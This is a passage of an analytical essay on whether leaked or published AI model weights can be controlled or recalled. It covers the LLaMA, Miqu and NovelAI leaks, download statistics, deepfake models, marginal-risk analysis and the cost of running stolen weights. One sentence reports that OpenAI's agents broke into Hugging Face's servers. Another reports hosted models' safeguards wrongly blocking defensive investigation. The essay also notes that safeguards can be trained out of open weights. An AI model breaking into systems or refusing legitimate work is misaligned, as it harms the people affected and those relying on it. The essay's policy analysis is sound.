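with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. If a question turns into the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the model answers 3. If another question turns into x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, it answers 2. Suppose the first answer should have been 4. Raising w₁ to 3 corrects it but also changes the second answer from 2 to 3. Raising w₂ instead leaves the second answer alone but changes the answer to every other question in which x₂ is not zero. With two weights, anyone can check this by hand. With 816 billion, nobody can work out in advance every answer that an edit will change.

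Researchers can make some precise edits to a model's weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues changed a language model's answer about a particular fact by altering weights in a single layer. But in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues found that such edits often fail to carry over to related facts. A model edited to give someone a different father may still give the old answer about that person's siblings.

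People usually repair a model by training it further, which anyone with the weights and enough hardware can do. They then have to test it by asking it questions, because they cannot tell whether the fault is gone by reading the new weights. Readable code does not guarantee safety either. The dangerous Log4j feature had been in public source code since 2013, eight years before the danger became widely known.

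### A place without governments

In the 1990s some writers expected the whole internet to escape control. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* in February 1996. He told governments that they had no sovereignty online and no methods of enforcement that anyone there had reason to fear. Part of his argument was that whatever the human mind creates "can be reproduced and distributed infinitely at no cost". He also thought that existing property laws could not apply online because they were based on matter, and cyberspace contained none.

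The lawyers David Johnson and David Post made a more careful case the same year in *Law and Borders*. A country's laws normally apply inside its borders because its police work there, most of the effects of what people do there occur there, and its residents have the best claim to decide the rules. Visitors who cross the border also know that the rules are changing. But a web page is as easy to reach from a distant country as from a neighboring one. If each country applied its own law to the page, the page's author would have to obey all those laws at once. Johnson and Post proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place, where users and network operators would make most of the rules.

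Ten years later, Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu replied in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) that governments had been applying their laws online all along. Their best-known example is a French lawsuit from 2000 over Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo's American auction site. French law prohibited displaying such items for sale, and people in France could see the listings. Yahoo said it could not tell which visitors were French, although it was already showing them advertisements in French. Experts told the court that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French visitors from their internet addresses, and close to 90% if it also asked their nationality.

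The judge ordered Yahoo to block French users or pay 100,000 francs a day. A French court could reach the assets of Yahoo's subsidiary in France. In early 2001 Yahoo banned most Nazi items from its auctions everywhere, though it denied that the ruling was the reason.

Governments often didn't need to reach the person who had published something, because they could put pressure on a company that the publisher or the audience relied on. In 2002, for example, New York's attorney general got Citibank to stop processing credit card payments to online casinos, many of which were abroad. Gamblers could still find other ways to pay. Goldsmith and Wu accept that some people evade such controls, but point out that the same is true of ordinary laws. A rule can work well enough by making an activity more expensive or inconvenient.

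Post had answered an earlier version of this argument in 2002 by saying that scale matters. A few multinational companies had always had to deal with several countries' laws, but the internet could put everyone with a website in that position. This worry about fairness is reasonable, but in practice a small publisher with no staff or money abroad has little to fear from a foreign court. That makes the problem smaller and also reduces courts' control.

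The Yahoo evidence concerns material on a company's own servers. When Yahoo removed an auction page, it disappeared for everyone, much as Fable did when Anthropic switched it off. But a song on thousands of home computers did not disappear when a file-sharing company closed. Most people visited the web through companies that a government could find, rather than keeping their own copies, although Barlow was right that they could copy almost anything online for nothing.

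### Free access to the uncensored internet

China controls the internet more thoroughly than any other large country. Its Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites, including Google, YouTube and *The New York Times*. People can get round it with a VPN, a service that sends their traffic through a computer abroad. In the mid-2010s, some VPNs were free and others cost up to $25 a month, but only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly paid for one.

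The block may have kept the others from news they wanted to read, or they may not have wanted it much. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tried to find out which by giving students free access to blocked sites. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing, telling them only that the research was about the beliefs and behaviour of Chinese students. They set aside 331 who already used tools to get round the firewall. They randomly chose two-thirds of the rest to receive a fast, reliable service of this kind, which took less than a minute to set up and was free for 18 months.

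Without further encouragement, only 55% of the students who received the uncensored service activated it. When the researchers gave other students a free subscription to a Chinese video site, 86% activated it within a week. Many of those who activated the uncensored service used it for Google and social media, but fewer than 5% of active users regularly visited foreign news websites, and that number did not grow over the following months.

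Chen and Yang also gave some randomly chosen students four months of encouragement. For the first two months, these students got newsletters about blocked websites and the events they covered, which made little difference to what they read. Over the next two months, the researchers ran four quizzes, each paying $2.50 to students who found an answer on the front page of the *Times*'s Chinese edition. Those who had activated the service then read the site for an average of 5.6 minutes a week.

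The encouraged students kept reading the *Times* after the payments stopped. On average, including those who never activated the service, they spent 3.4 minutes a week more on it than students given access alone. That is about a quarter of the 12.9 minutes a week that paying subscribers in the United States spent on the paper's website. When the free period ended, 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew the service.

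Reading the news also changed their opinions. The encouraged students trusted China's government 21.3% less than students without access did, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* So the government had a reason to keep people away from foreign news, even if few were looking for it.

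Chen and Yang doubt that fear was the main reason for the lack of interest, because $2.50 seems too little to overcome a serious fear of the authorities. Most users also looked at pornography through the service, although they knew that it logged their browsing. The researchers think the students underestimated how valuable foreign news would be to them. Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look", but his results suggest that this is not enough, since the newsletters did so and had little effect. The students changed their habits after spending some time reading.

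The participants were mostly students at one of China's best universities, so the exact numbers may not hold for other people. The experiment was also too small to show how the government would react if millions of people got access at once. It is still unusually strong evidence, because the researchers assigned access at random and recorded which foreign sites the students visited.

The information did not spread very far between students. If one student followed foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Chen and Yang put this figure into a simple model and found that censorship could survive even if many more students got free access. But if every student also got the encouragement, the news would eventually reach all students.

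### Censorship by inconvenience

The political scientist Margaret Roberts explains in *Censored* (2018) why a government might leave such gaps in its firewall. Threatening everyone who reads a banned article would be expensive and would draw attention to the article. China therefore directs most of its threats at journalists, activists and others with large audiences. For everyone else, it uses what she calls friction, such as slow connections and missing search results, and floods the internet with distracting or favourable material. A reader whose page will not load may blame the connection and look at something else.

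Friction works well because interest varies so much from person to person. Suppose that 90 people out of 100 would spend up to a minute getting access to something they want to read, and the other ten would spend up to 1,000 minutes. An obstacle that takes two minutes to get past stops the 90. Making it take 500 minutes stops nobody else. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a small obstacle can greatly reduce the number of users without affecting the most determined ones.

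Small obstacles work less well against something that people already use every day. William Hobbs and Roberts found that when China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, many Instagram users there got tools to bypass the firewall and then visited other blocked websites for the first time. Some students in Chen and Yang's study likewise spent more time on *The Economist* once they noticed that the government had blocked it.

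Chen and Yang's experiment also shows a limit to Roberts's explanation. They removed nearly all the friction, and most students still ignored foreign news. Years of inconvenience had probably kept the students from forming a habit of reading it, and removing the inconvenience did not create one. Desktop Linux has a similar problem, because someone who has used Windows since school may never try a free alternative.

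Whether friction is enough depends on what a government wants to prevent. A government that wants to stop banned news from becoming common knowledge can tolerate the 3% of internet users who pay for a VPN, many of whom need one for work. But deterring the other 97% does little to keep a dangerous file from anyone who would use it in an attack, because most of those people would never have done any harm with it.

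## What has happened when model weights were released or leaked?

By 2026, model weights had leaked to the public at least three times, and developers had deliberately published weights many thousands of times. These cases add to the evidence from songs and encryption programs on whether one leaked copy is enough for a file to spread widely and whether a release can be undone.

### NovelAI, October 2022

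In October 2022 Anlatan, the small American company that runs the subscription story-writing service NovelAI, added a generator for anime-style images. It had made the generator by further training Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model released that summer. Customers could generate images from text descriptions, but Anlatan kept the weights private. Within days someone broke into the company's GitHub account and other storage. A torrent of the weights and much of the company's code then appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

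People who got the leaked NovelAI model from strangers checked their copies by trying to reproduce a picture that NovelAI's own service had drawn of Asuka, a character from *Neon Genesis Evangelion*. An image generator should draw the same picture every time it is given the same description, settings and starting random number, so a match meant that the copy was good and had been set up correctly. Users called this the "Hello Asuka" test.

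Anlatan responded with copyright notices. A Japanese post on Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, reproduces complaints that the company sent to Google in November 2022, more than a month after the leak, about a shared program that people used to distribute the weights. In a notice to GitHub, Anlatan said it had caught the same user sharing its model and code a second time.

Such notices can get a link removed from a website that obeys US law, but they don't stop a torrent. They are also hard to apply to new models that contain the old one. The Hugging Face post is a complaint about Anything V3, a popular anime model that many users believe is a merge of NovelAI's weights with others.

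### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in late February 2023. According to CyberScoop, Meta offered the full weights only to researchers it approved case by case. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that government officials and members of civil society could also get access. About a week after the announcement, a 4chan user posted a torrent of all the models.

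The models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. At two bytes per weight, they total about 236 gigabytes, which would cost $26 to send at Google's retail price. Several torrents soon circulated, and CyberScoop found that someone had proposed that Meta's GitHub page link to one of them.

Meta got GitHub to take down a program that downloaded the leaked weights, but the torrents kept working. The company said it would keep sharing models with researchers. That July it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, which left it little reason to pursue copies of the old one.

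Vetting each applicant gives weak protection when there are many of them. If each of *n* recipients independently leaks the file with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the file, the chance of a leak would be about 1% with ten recipients and 63% with a thousand. These figures are invented, and Meta did not say how many people it had approved, but the example illustrates why a developer can choose its recipients carefully and still have the file leak.

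### Miqu, January 2024

At the end of January 2024, an anonymous user put a language model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan. VentureBeat reported that its answers resembled those of the French company Mistral's models, and that some people wondered whether Mistral had leaked it for publicity. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He called Miqu an old model that Mistral had trained "and distributed quite openly" (Dataconomy, 2024).

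The leaked model was old, but according to The Decoder, it mostly matched or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, in users' first tests. The leaked file was a compressed version, so users never got the full quality of the original. But they converted it into a format suitable for further training and used it to build new models.

The file also carried a watermark, which can help a company work out whose copy has leaked, but it did not stop the copy from working. Mistral seems to have accepted the loss, and Mensch commented on the upload, suggesting that the anonymous user might credit the company.

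### Leaks in 2025 and 2026

The best-known leak of 2026 exposed source code rather than model weights. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that in March Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming assistant, because of an error in packaging the software. Anthropic asked GitHub to remove more than 8,000 copies. Futurism's *Rules For Thee* reports that Anthropic also said the leak had not exposed the model's weights. The Decoder pointed out that competitors now had a blueprint for the product, but anyone using the leaked program still needed a model for it to call.

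In autumn 2026, Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that Reuters knew of only a few cases of stolen model weights. The article describes letters from Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asking five American AI companies for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights.

The public record probably misses some thefts, because companies have little reason to announce them and a spy agency that stole a valuable model would be unlikely to release it publicly. The known leaks mostly came from people who wanted everyone to have the file, so we can learn a lot from them about how fast a public leak spreads but very little about how often weights are stolen.

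### Taking back a published model

In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher published GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on posts from one of 4chan's most offensive boards. Hugging Face blocked access to it within days, but by then users had downloaded it more than 1,000 times, and copies remained available elsewhere.

Researchers at Microsoft withdrew a model even faster in April 2024. They deleted WizardLM-2 about a day after releasing it and said they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Other people uploaded their copies to Hugging Face, as the model's open-source licence allowed. The team had also announced a version with 70 billion weights but had not uploaded it before the withdrawal, and it never became public.

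Stable Diffusion 1.5 is probably the most popular model that a developer has tried to take down. Runway, which had published it, deleted it from Hugging Face in August 2024 without explaining why. Many programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working, much as other projects had when left-pad disappeared. Users soon uploaded replacements.

Download records show that the deletion of Stable Diffusion 1.5 made little difference. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) ranked the models added to Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025. One copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 received 2.4% of all downloads of these models and another received 1.1%. Their combined 3.5% was more than the 2.8% for DeepSeek-R1, the most downloaded new model of the year.

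CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that people who have a model's weights can remove the safeguards added in training, for example by training the model further. The developer cannot patch these altered copies because, like old copies of Log4j, they are on other people's computers.

### How many people use open-weight models?

Hugging Face had more than 3 million public models by the end of November 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). Figures from that summer, summarised by theCUBE Research, show that 85.6% of models had been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total, while 1.5% of the site's repositories (folders that hold a model's files) accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

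Another widely available figure is probably wrong. Hugging Face (2026) wrote in its spring report that the 200 most downloaded models accounted for 49.6% of downloads. Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work at the company, give the same percentage for 2,875 models, which are all those that ranked in the top 200 in at least one week between June 2020 and August 2025. Someone seems to have mistaken the weekly lists for a single list. Downloads are still very concentrated on either count.

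The most popular model family is Alibaba's Qwen. In August 2026 Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads in six months and over 300,000 derivatives (models other people had made from Qwen), according to Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google*. Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads in 2026 for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion downloads and 151,448 derivatives for Qwen. Alibaba's and Hugging Face's figures for Qwen may both be right, since Hugging Face cannot count downloads from other sites, including one that Alibaba runs.

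Two billion downloads is about one for every four people alive, so it is not the number of users. As with Log4j, one automated program can account for many downloads, because each is only a request for certain files, as Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* explains. Longpre and colleagues found that automatic tests for vLLM, a program for running models, kept fetching a small old model that few people used. To reduce this problem, they counted at most one download per user per day and, for many comparisons, ignored downloads of models more than a year old.

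The count can also be too low. A company may download a model once and serve it to millions of customers, and Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, note that this could appear as a single download. They compared downloads of about 1,500 leading language models with traffic on OpenRouter, the service that connects users to many models, and found some large differences:

- Meta's Llama family still had the second-highest total of downloads in March 2026, at 476 million. But since August 2025 its share of the traffic had been zero. (The traffic data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so some people may still have been using Llama there.)
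- A model that the Chinese company Xiaomi released in December 2025 had 27.2% of the traffic by January, with no comparable rise in downloads.

Small models, those with fewer than 10 billion weights, also accounted for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. They estimate that a model with 1.5 billion weights typically gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, because it is cheaper to run and programmers often use it in automated tests. The huge totals are therefore a poor measure of how widely the most capable open models have spread, which are usually the ones people worry about.

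American politicians have begun to worry about businesses that depend on Chinese models. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a committee on China found that these models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track. The report discusses Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), it warns that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

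The committees base that warning on the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment American phone networks bought because it was cheap and later had to replace. The analogy is weak because someone has to climb a mast to replace an antenna, whereas a business can often switch models by changing some settings and testing the result. Switching is harder if the business has trained the model on its own data, and a business may not know that a supplier's product contains the model. The difficulty of switching therefore depends on how businesses use these models, which the committees say is hard to find out.

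### Models for making deepfakes

The clearest measurements of harm from downloadable models concern fake pictures of real people. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford searched the public records of Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for modified models that could produce pictures of an identifiable person. Most of these are small add-on files that adjust a published model such as Stable Diffusion, and someone can make one from about 20 photographs on a good home computer.

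They found almost 35,000 such models, which users had downloaded nearly 15 million times since late 2022, an average of roughly 430 times each. Women were the targets of 96% of them. Some of these women were famous, while others had only a few thousand followers on Instagram. Many models had labels suggesting they were meant for sexual images, although both sites banned this.

The study counts tools, so it cannot show how many pictures people made or how many women were harmed. Some downloads came from automated programs, and some of the pictures were presumably harmless, but the study leaves out private copies and other websites. It is strong evidence of a large supply of these models and of demand for them.

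Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Users had saved many of them, and that July the news site 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face. That was far fewer than the researchers had counted. Removing the models from the main site did not destroy them, but it probably made many of them harder to find.

### What does a release add?

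People could make fake nude pictures before anyone released an image model, and they could look up dangerous information before language models existed. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics of open releases should therefore estimate the marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with closed models and older technology. They divided the task into six steps:

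1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The paper concluded that earlier research on misuse was not enough to establish the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, because much of it had skipped some of these steps. A study might show, for example, that a model could help with part of a dangerous task, but not check whether a search engine would have helped as much.

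They reached different conclusions in their two worked examples. They thought open models added little to the danger of attackers finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged the added risk of sexual deepfakes considerable, because open models made such pictures easier to produce, no provider could monitor how the models were used, and effective defences were hard to find. The Oxford study's results a year later are consistent with that judgement.

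The judgement about software flaws applied to the models of early 2024, so it would be unwise to rely on it now. If someone released a model as good at finding and exploiting flaws as Anthropic's Mythos 5, the comparison would be with a hosted model that most people cannot use.

Hosted models do not always have effective safeguards, however. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's hosted chatbot Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Comparisons between open and hosted image models should include what providers can still change later, because xAI could restrict Grok for everyone after the outcry, which nobody can do to a downloaded model. The marginal risk of an open image model would look small if it were compared only with Grok as it was that month.

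The test can also miss risk that builds up across releases if developers apply it to one release at a time. Once a model is public, it becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one, which then passes if it adds only a little more risk. If each of ten releases raised a risk by 10% over the one before, every developer could call its own addition small, but the total would be about 2.6 times the original risk. Someone also has to measure the whole series against a fixed starting point.

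Releasing weights can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with hosted models, but the models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports. That month more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Some signatories sell chips or hosting to people who run open-weight models, but the Hugging Face case supports their argument that defenders benefit from models they control.

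### How far behind are the open models?

How much a release adds depends a good deal on how long closed models have had the same abilities. Researchers usually measure this as a lag. If a closed model first reached a certain score on a test in January and an open model first reached it in May, the lag is four months.

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average lag at about three months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave a range of four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December. Hugging Face's report of November 2026 gives the most recent figure, two to five months on a combined ranking by the data project AI World, according to 凤凰网.

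These figures are not measurements of one quantity over time, because each depends on its choice of tests and models. Even a consistent series could mislead. If *g* is the gap in score and *v* is the number of points that the best closed models gain each month, the lag is roughly

g / v

If open models trail closed models by six points, they are six months behind when closed models gain one point a month and three months behind when closed models gain two. The lag in months can therefore shrink while the gap in ability stays the same.

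Test scores probably overstate the abilities of some open models too. Developers can train for well-known public tests, and a model distilled from a better one may copy its answers to common questions without being as reliable on unfamiliar work. According to CBS News, Moonshot AI itself says its Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, though it beats some of them in certain categories. Comparisons with models sold to the public also leave out those that companies keep to themselves or share with a few partners.

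With a lag of only a few months, open models may catch up with a closed model before a careful study of it is finished. A government that intends to act before a dangerous ability becomes publicly available would then have to rely on early and incomplete evidence.

### Are weights as hard to recall as songs?

The leaks support the claim that one escaped copy is enough for a model to spread widely, at least if many people want it. A single torrent spread LLaMA around the world in days, and a single upload did the same for Miqu. In each case, someone was willing to share the file, others could find it on well-known websites, and many enthusiasts were able to test and run it. An obscure model would probably attract no more interest than the millions on Hugging Face that hardly anyone downloads.

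The leaks do not show that a closely guarded frontier model will escape. Meta had already sent LLaMA to researchers outside the company, and Mistral had given Miqu to customers. NovelAI's weights were stolen in a break-in, but NovelAI was a small company that had adapted a public model. The darknet argument about piracy applied to widely distributed files and excluded industrial secrets. LLaMA was already close to a widely distributed file. The best models of OpenAI and Anthropic are not, and whether they escape depends on how well the companies protect them.

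The claim that a release cannot be undone has held up even better. GPT-4chan, WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 all remained available after being deleted from the site where each first appeared, and WizardLM-2's developers kept back only the part they had not yet published. Removing a model from a popular site can mean that fewer people find it, but there is no good example of a developer recalling a model that the public wanted.

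Old models eventually lose most of their users. Few people now need the original LLaMA, because they can legally download much better models for free, whereas a song from 2023 is as good as it ever was. But people switch to a newer model only if it does what they want. If later models refuse to make sexual images of a real woman, someone who wants those images has a reason to keep using the old copy.

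## Does having the weights mean having the capability?

An ordinary laptop can play a downloaded film but cannot load a trillion-weight model. Whether having the file gives someone the model's abilities depends on how much suitable hardware they need and what it costs.

### What it takes to run a trillion-weight model

For each token it produces, a computer must read and calculate with every weight the token passes through. Disks are far too slow for this, so operators keep the whole file in fast memory attached to specialised chips (accelerators, or GPUs). An H200, one of Nvidia's older data-centre chips, has 141 gigabytes of this memory. A standard machine with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, just enough for a 1-terabyte model. Spheron, which rents out chips, reports that Moonshot AI's trillion-weight Kimi K2.6 fits on one such machine at one byte per weight, with about 128 gigabytes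 to spare.

The spare memory holds a running record of each conversation, so the chips don't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, this record takes about 0.28 gigabytes for a Kimi K2.6 conversation of 8,500 tokens. A programming session of 128,000 tokens would need about 4.2 gigabytes, so one machine has room for roughly 30 such sessions.

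The arithmetic is light by comparison. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its weights for each token, which takes about 64 billion operations at two per weight. When the model is generating text, the chips spend most of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory.

Operators therefore serve many users at once, because a chip that has fetched a weight can use it for everyone who is waiting. Epoch AI worked out the saving for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips, with the weights compressed to half a byte each. Writing 1,000 tokens for each of *B* users takes about

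868 + 0.5B milliseconds

Reading the weights takes 868 milliseconds however many users there are, and the rest of the time is spent reading each user's record. A hundred users together wait 918 milliseconds, only slightly longer than one user alone, so the cost per user falls by about 99%. The formula's figure for a single user is too high, because one user needs only some of the weights, and real chips are slower than their specifications. But the saving is still large, which is why a company with millions of customers can run a big model much more cheaply per answer than a person at home can.

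### One machine, or 334

Nebius, another company that rents out chips, raised its price for an H200 to $5.40 an hour from 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Eight of them for a year cost

8 × $5.40 × 8,760 hours = $378,432

Rental prices vary widely. Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026) gives the company's own July price as $3.49, at which the machine would cost about $245,000 a year. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' prices at $10 or more, or over $700,000 a year. Both companies rent out chips, so they have an interest in making rivals look expensive.

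Now suppose that someone wants 10,000 agents working around the clock. (An agent is a model that a program calls again and again to carry out a task.) SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, has measured how many users an H200 system can serve with Moonshot's trillion-weight models. At 30 tokens a second for each user, SemiAnalysis found that it could serve about 30 at once, and its figures for output per chip imply a machine with eight chips. If *A* is the number of agents and *u* the number that one machine can serve, the number of machines is

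A / u = 10,000 / 30 ≈ 334

At Nebius's price, they would cost $126 million a year.

| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Sending the 1-terabyte file once, at Google Cloud's retail price | $112 |
| Renting one eight-chip machine for an hour | $43 |
| Renting it for a day | $1,037 |
| Renting it for a year | $378,000 |
| Renting 334 machines for a year | $126 million |

Running the model on one machine for a year costs about 3,400 times as much as transferring the file once, and running 10,000 agents for a year costs over a million times as much. Agents on the same machine share one copy of the file, so even sending a separate copy to each of the 334 machines would cost only about $37,000, which hardly affects the total.

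The $126 million is a rough figure. Slowing the agents to 23 tokens a second would cut it to $84 million, and speeding them up to 37 would raise it to $172 million. SemiAnalysis tested a compressed version of the model on requests of about 8,000 tokens, but agents often work with much longer texts, which would require more machines. On the other hand, agents need no computation while they wait for other programs to finish.

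Companies that own many GPUs also pay much less than people who rent them. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* assumes an H200 costs the largest cloud companies $1.22 an hour, less than a quarter of Nebius's price. At that rate, the 10,000 agents would cost about $29 million a year.

Even at Nebius's price, each agent costs only about $12,600 a year if 30 agents share a machine. Someone who wants a single agent has to rent the whole machine or find a host who is already serving other people. The hardware is therefore much cheaper per agent for an organisation that can keep it busy than for one person.

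### Ord's argument about stolen and published weights

A model can often do better on a hard problem if it uses more computation during inference (when the model is run), for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning or making many attempts. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argued that if most future progress came from this extra computation, stolen or published weights would be worth less, because whoever held them would still have to pay for the computation every time.

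Ord's rule of thumb is that using ten times as much computation on a task improves performance about as much as using 10^0.7, or about five, times as much in training. A hundred times as much computation during use is therefore worth about 25 times as much in training. The developer can pay for the extra training once, but extra computation during use costs money on every task.

This affects the developer too. The chips that trained a model can afterwards run many copies of it, millions by the estimate of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If each task needs 100 times more computation, those chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. A thief gets the file without the chips, so the same change could leave the thief able to do very little useful work with the model.

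Anyone can download Kimi K2.6, but few people can afford to run hundreds of agents on it for long. Spheron describes it as built for "swarms" of up to 300 agents working together. If all 300 wrote at once, at the speed in the example above, they would fill ten eight-chip machines and cost about $432 an hour.

Ord's argument is weaker against someone with only one important question. In an appendix, he writes the total computation for a model roughly as

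C ≈ ND + dNI

*N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of training tokens, *d* the number of questions people ask, and *I* the number of tokens in each answer. I have left out the later stages of training. For a model like GPT-4, he takes *D* to be about 10 trillion and *I* about 1,000. If a company answers tens of billions of questions, doubling *I* noticeably increases the total. If it answers only one, that answer would have to run to trillions of tokens to add much.

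A thief has no training budget and so still couldn't afford trillions of tokens, but could do a lot with far fewer. Serving 30 users at 30 tokens a second each, one machine generates about 78 million tokens a day, at a cost of about $1,000. That is 78,000 times the length of Ord's typical answer.

Ord points out that many methods reach a plateau, after which more computation adds nothing. Extra computation helps most where someone can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming. Some dangerous tasks can also be checked this way. For example, an attacker who asks a model for thousands of ways to break into a program can test each one and keep any that works.

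The argument also depends on how developers divide their spending between training models and running them. Ord was writing when larger training runs seemed to be producing disappointing results, and he presented the shift to computation during use as one scenario. Spending on the largest training runs has kept rising since then, so stealing a frontier model saves the thief more than in his example.

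He also described a scenario in which developers use the extra computation during training, so that its benefits end up in the weights. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It combined a neural network with a search through possible moves. Its developers repeatedly trained the network to predict what the network and the search together would choose. The finished program had a rating of 5,185 with the search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. The network alone still scored 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

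Someone who stole that network but had almost no hardware would have had a professional-level Go player. With enough hardware to run the search, they would have had one that no human could beat. A language model's weights also give their holder some ability immediately and more with extra computation. How much of the ability depends on that extra computation varies with the model and the task.

### Smaller models on home computers

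People with modest hardware can run smaller models. In 2025 Epoch AI looked at the best open-weight models that fit on a single top-of-the-range gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which costs less than $2,500. These models matched the scores that the best models of any kind had reached 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was 7.4 months on a test of difficult science questions and 12.4 months on a ranking based on users' preferences.

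To decide which models would fit, Epoch AI added up what has to go into the card's memory:

memory = weights + record of the conversation + overhead

It assumed that users compress the weights to about 0.54 bytes each. A model with 40 billion weights then takes about 20 gibibytes. The record of a roughly 8,000-token conversation adds 6.6 gibibytes, and the software that runs the model adds about 2. The total just fits into the card's 29.8 gibibytes.

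The result is weaker for models that reason at length. Such a model may write 20,000 tokens, and by the same calculation the record then grows to about 15 gibibytes, leaving room for only about 25 billion weights. Long reasoning is one of the main ways to get better answers, so the smaller models have less memory for it when it would help most. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real work may be longer.

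Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concluded that any frontier AI ability is likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, and that models for personal computers are accessible to billions of people. The second claim goes too far, because most personal computers are far less powerful than one with a $2,500 graphics card. The first claim is also too broad, because it generalizes from four measures to every ability a model might have.

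But the finding is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on the cost of hardware to keep an ability scarce. It also shows that the ability can come from a different model than the one people were worried about. A trillion-weight model leaked in January would still be too large for a gaming card a year later, but by then the card could run a smaller model with the same ability, which another developer trained, possibly by distilling a larger one, and chose to publish.

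Compression helps people run the original file too. Storing each of Kimi K2.6's weights in four bits instead of eight reduces the file to about 630 gigabytes, according to Spheron, so it fits on four of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Users can compress a model further and lose some quality, or keep part of it in ordinary computer memory and get slower answers.

The slower option may be good enough for one patient user. Kimi K2.6's 32 billion active weights take up about 17 gigabytes at 0.54 bytes each. A server that can hold the whole compressed file in ordinary memory and read 300 gigabytes a second from it could therefore in principle produce about 17 tokens a second, though a real one would probably be slower. Such a server is still expensive, but it costs far less than eight H200s.

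### Will large models go the way of films?

In 2002 films were still too large for most people to download, so file-sharing networks carried far more songs than films. Pirates compressed films to fit on a CD and home connections got faster, so within a few years a film's size hardly protected it from copying.

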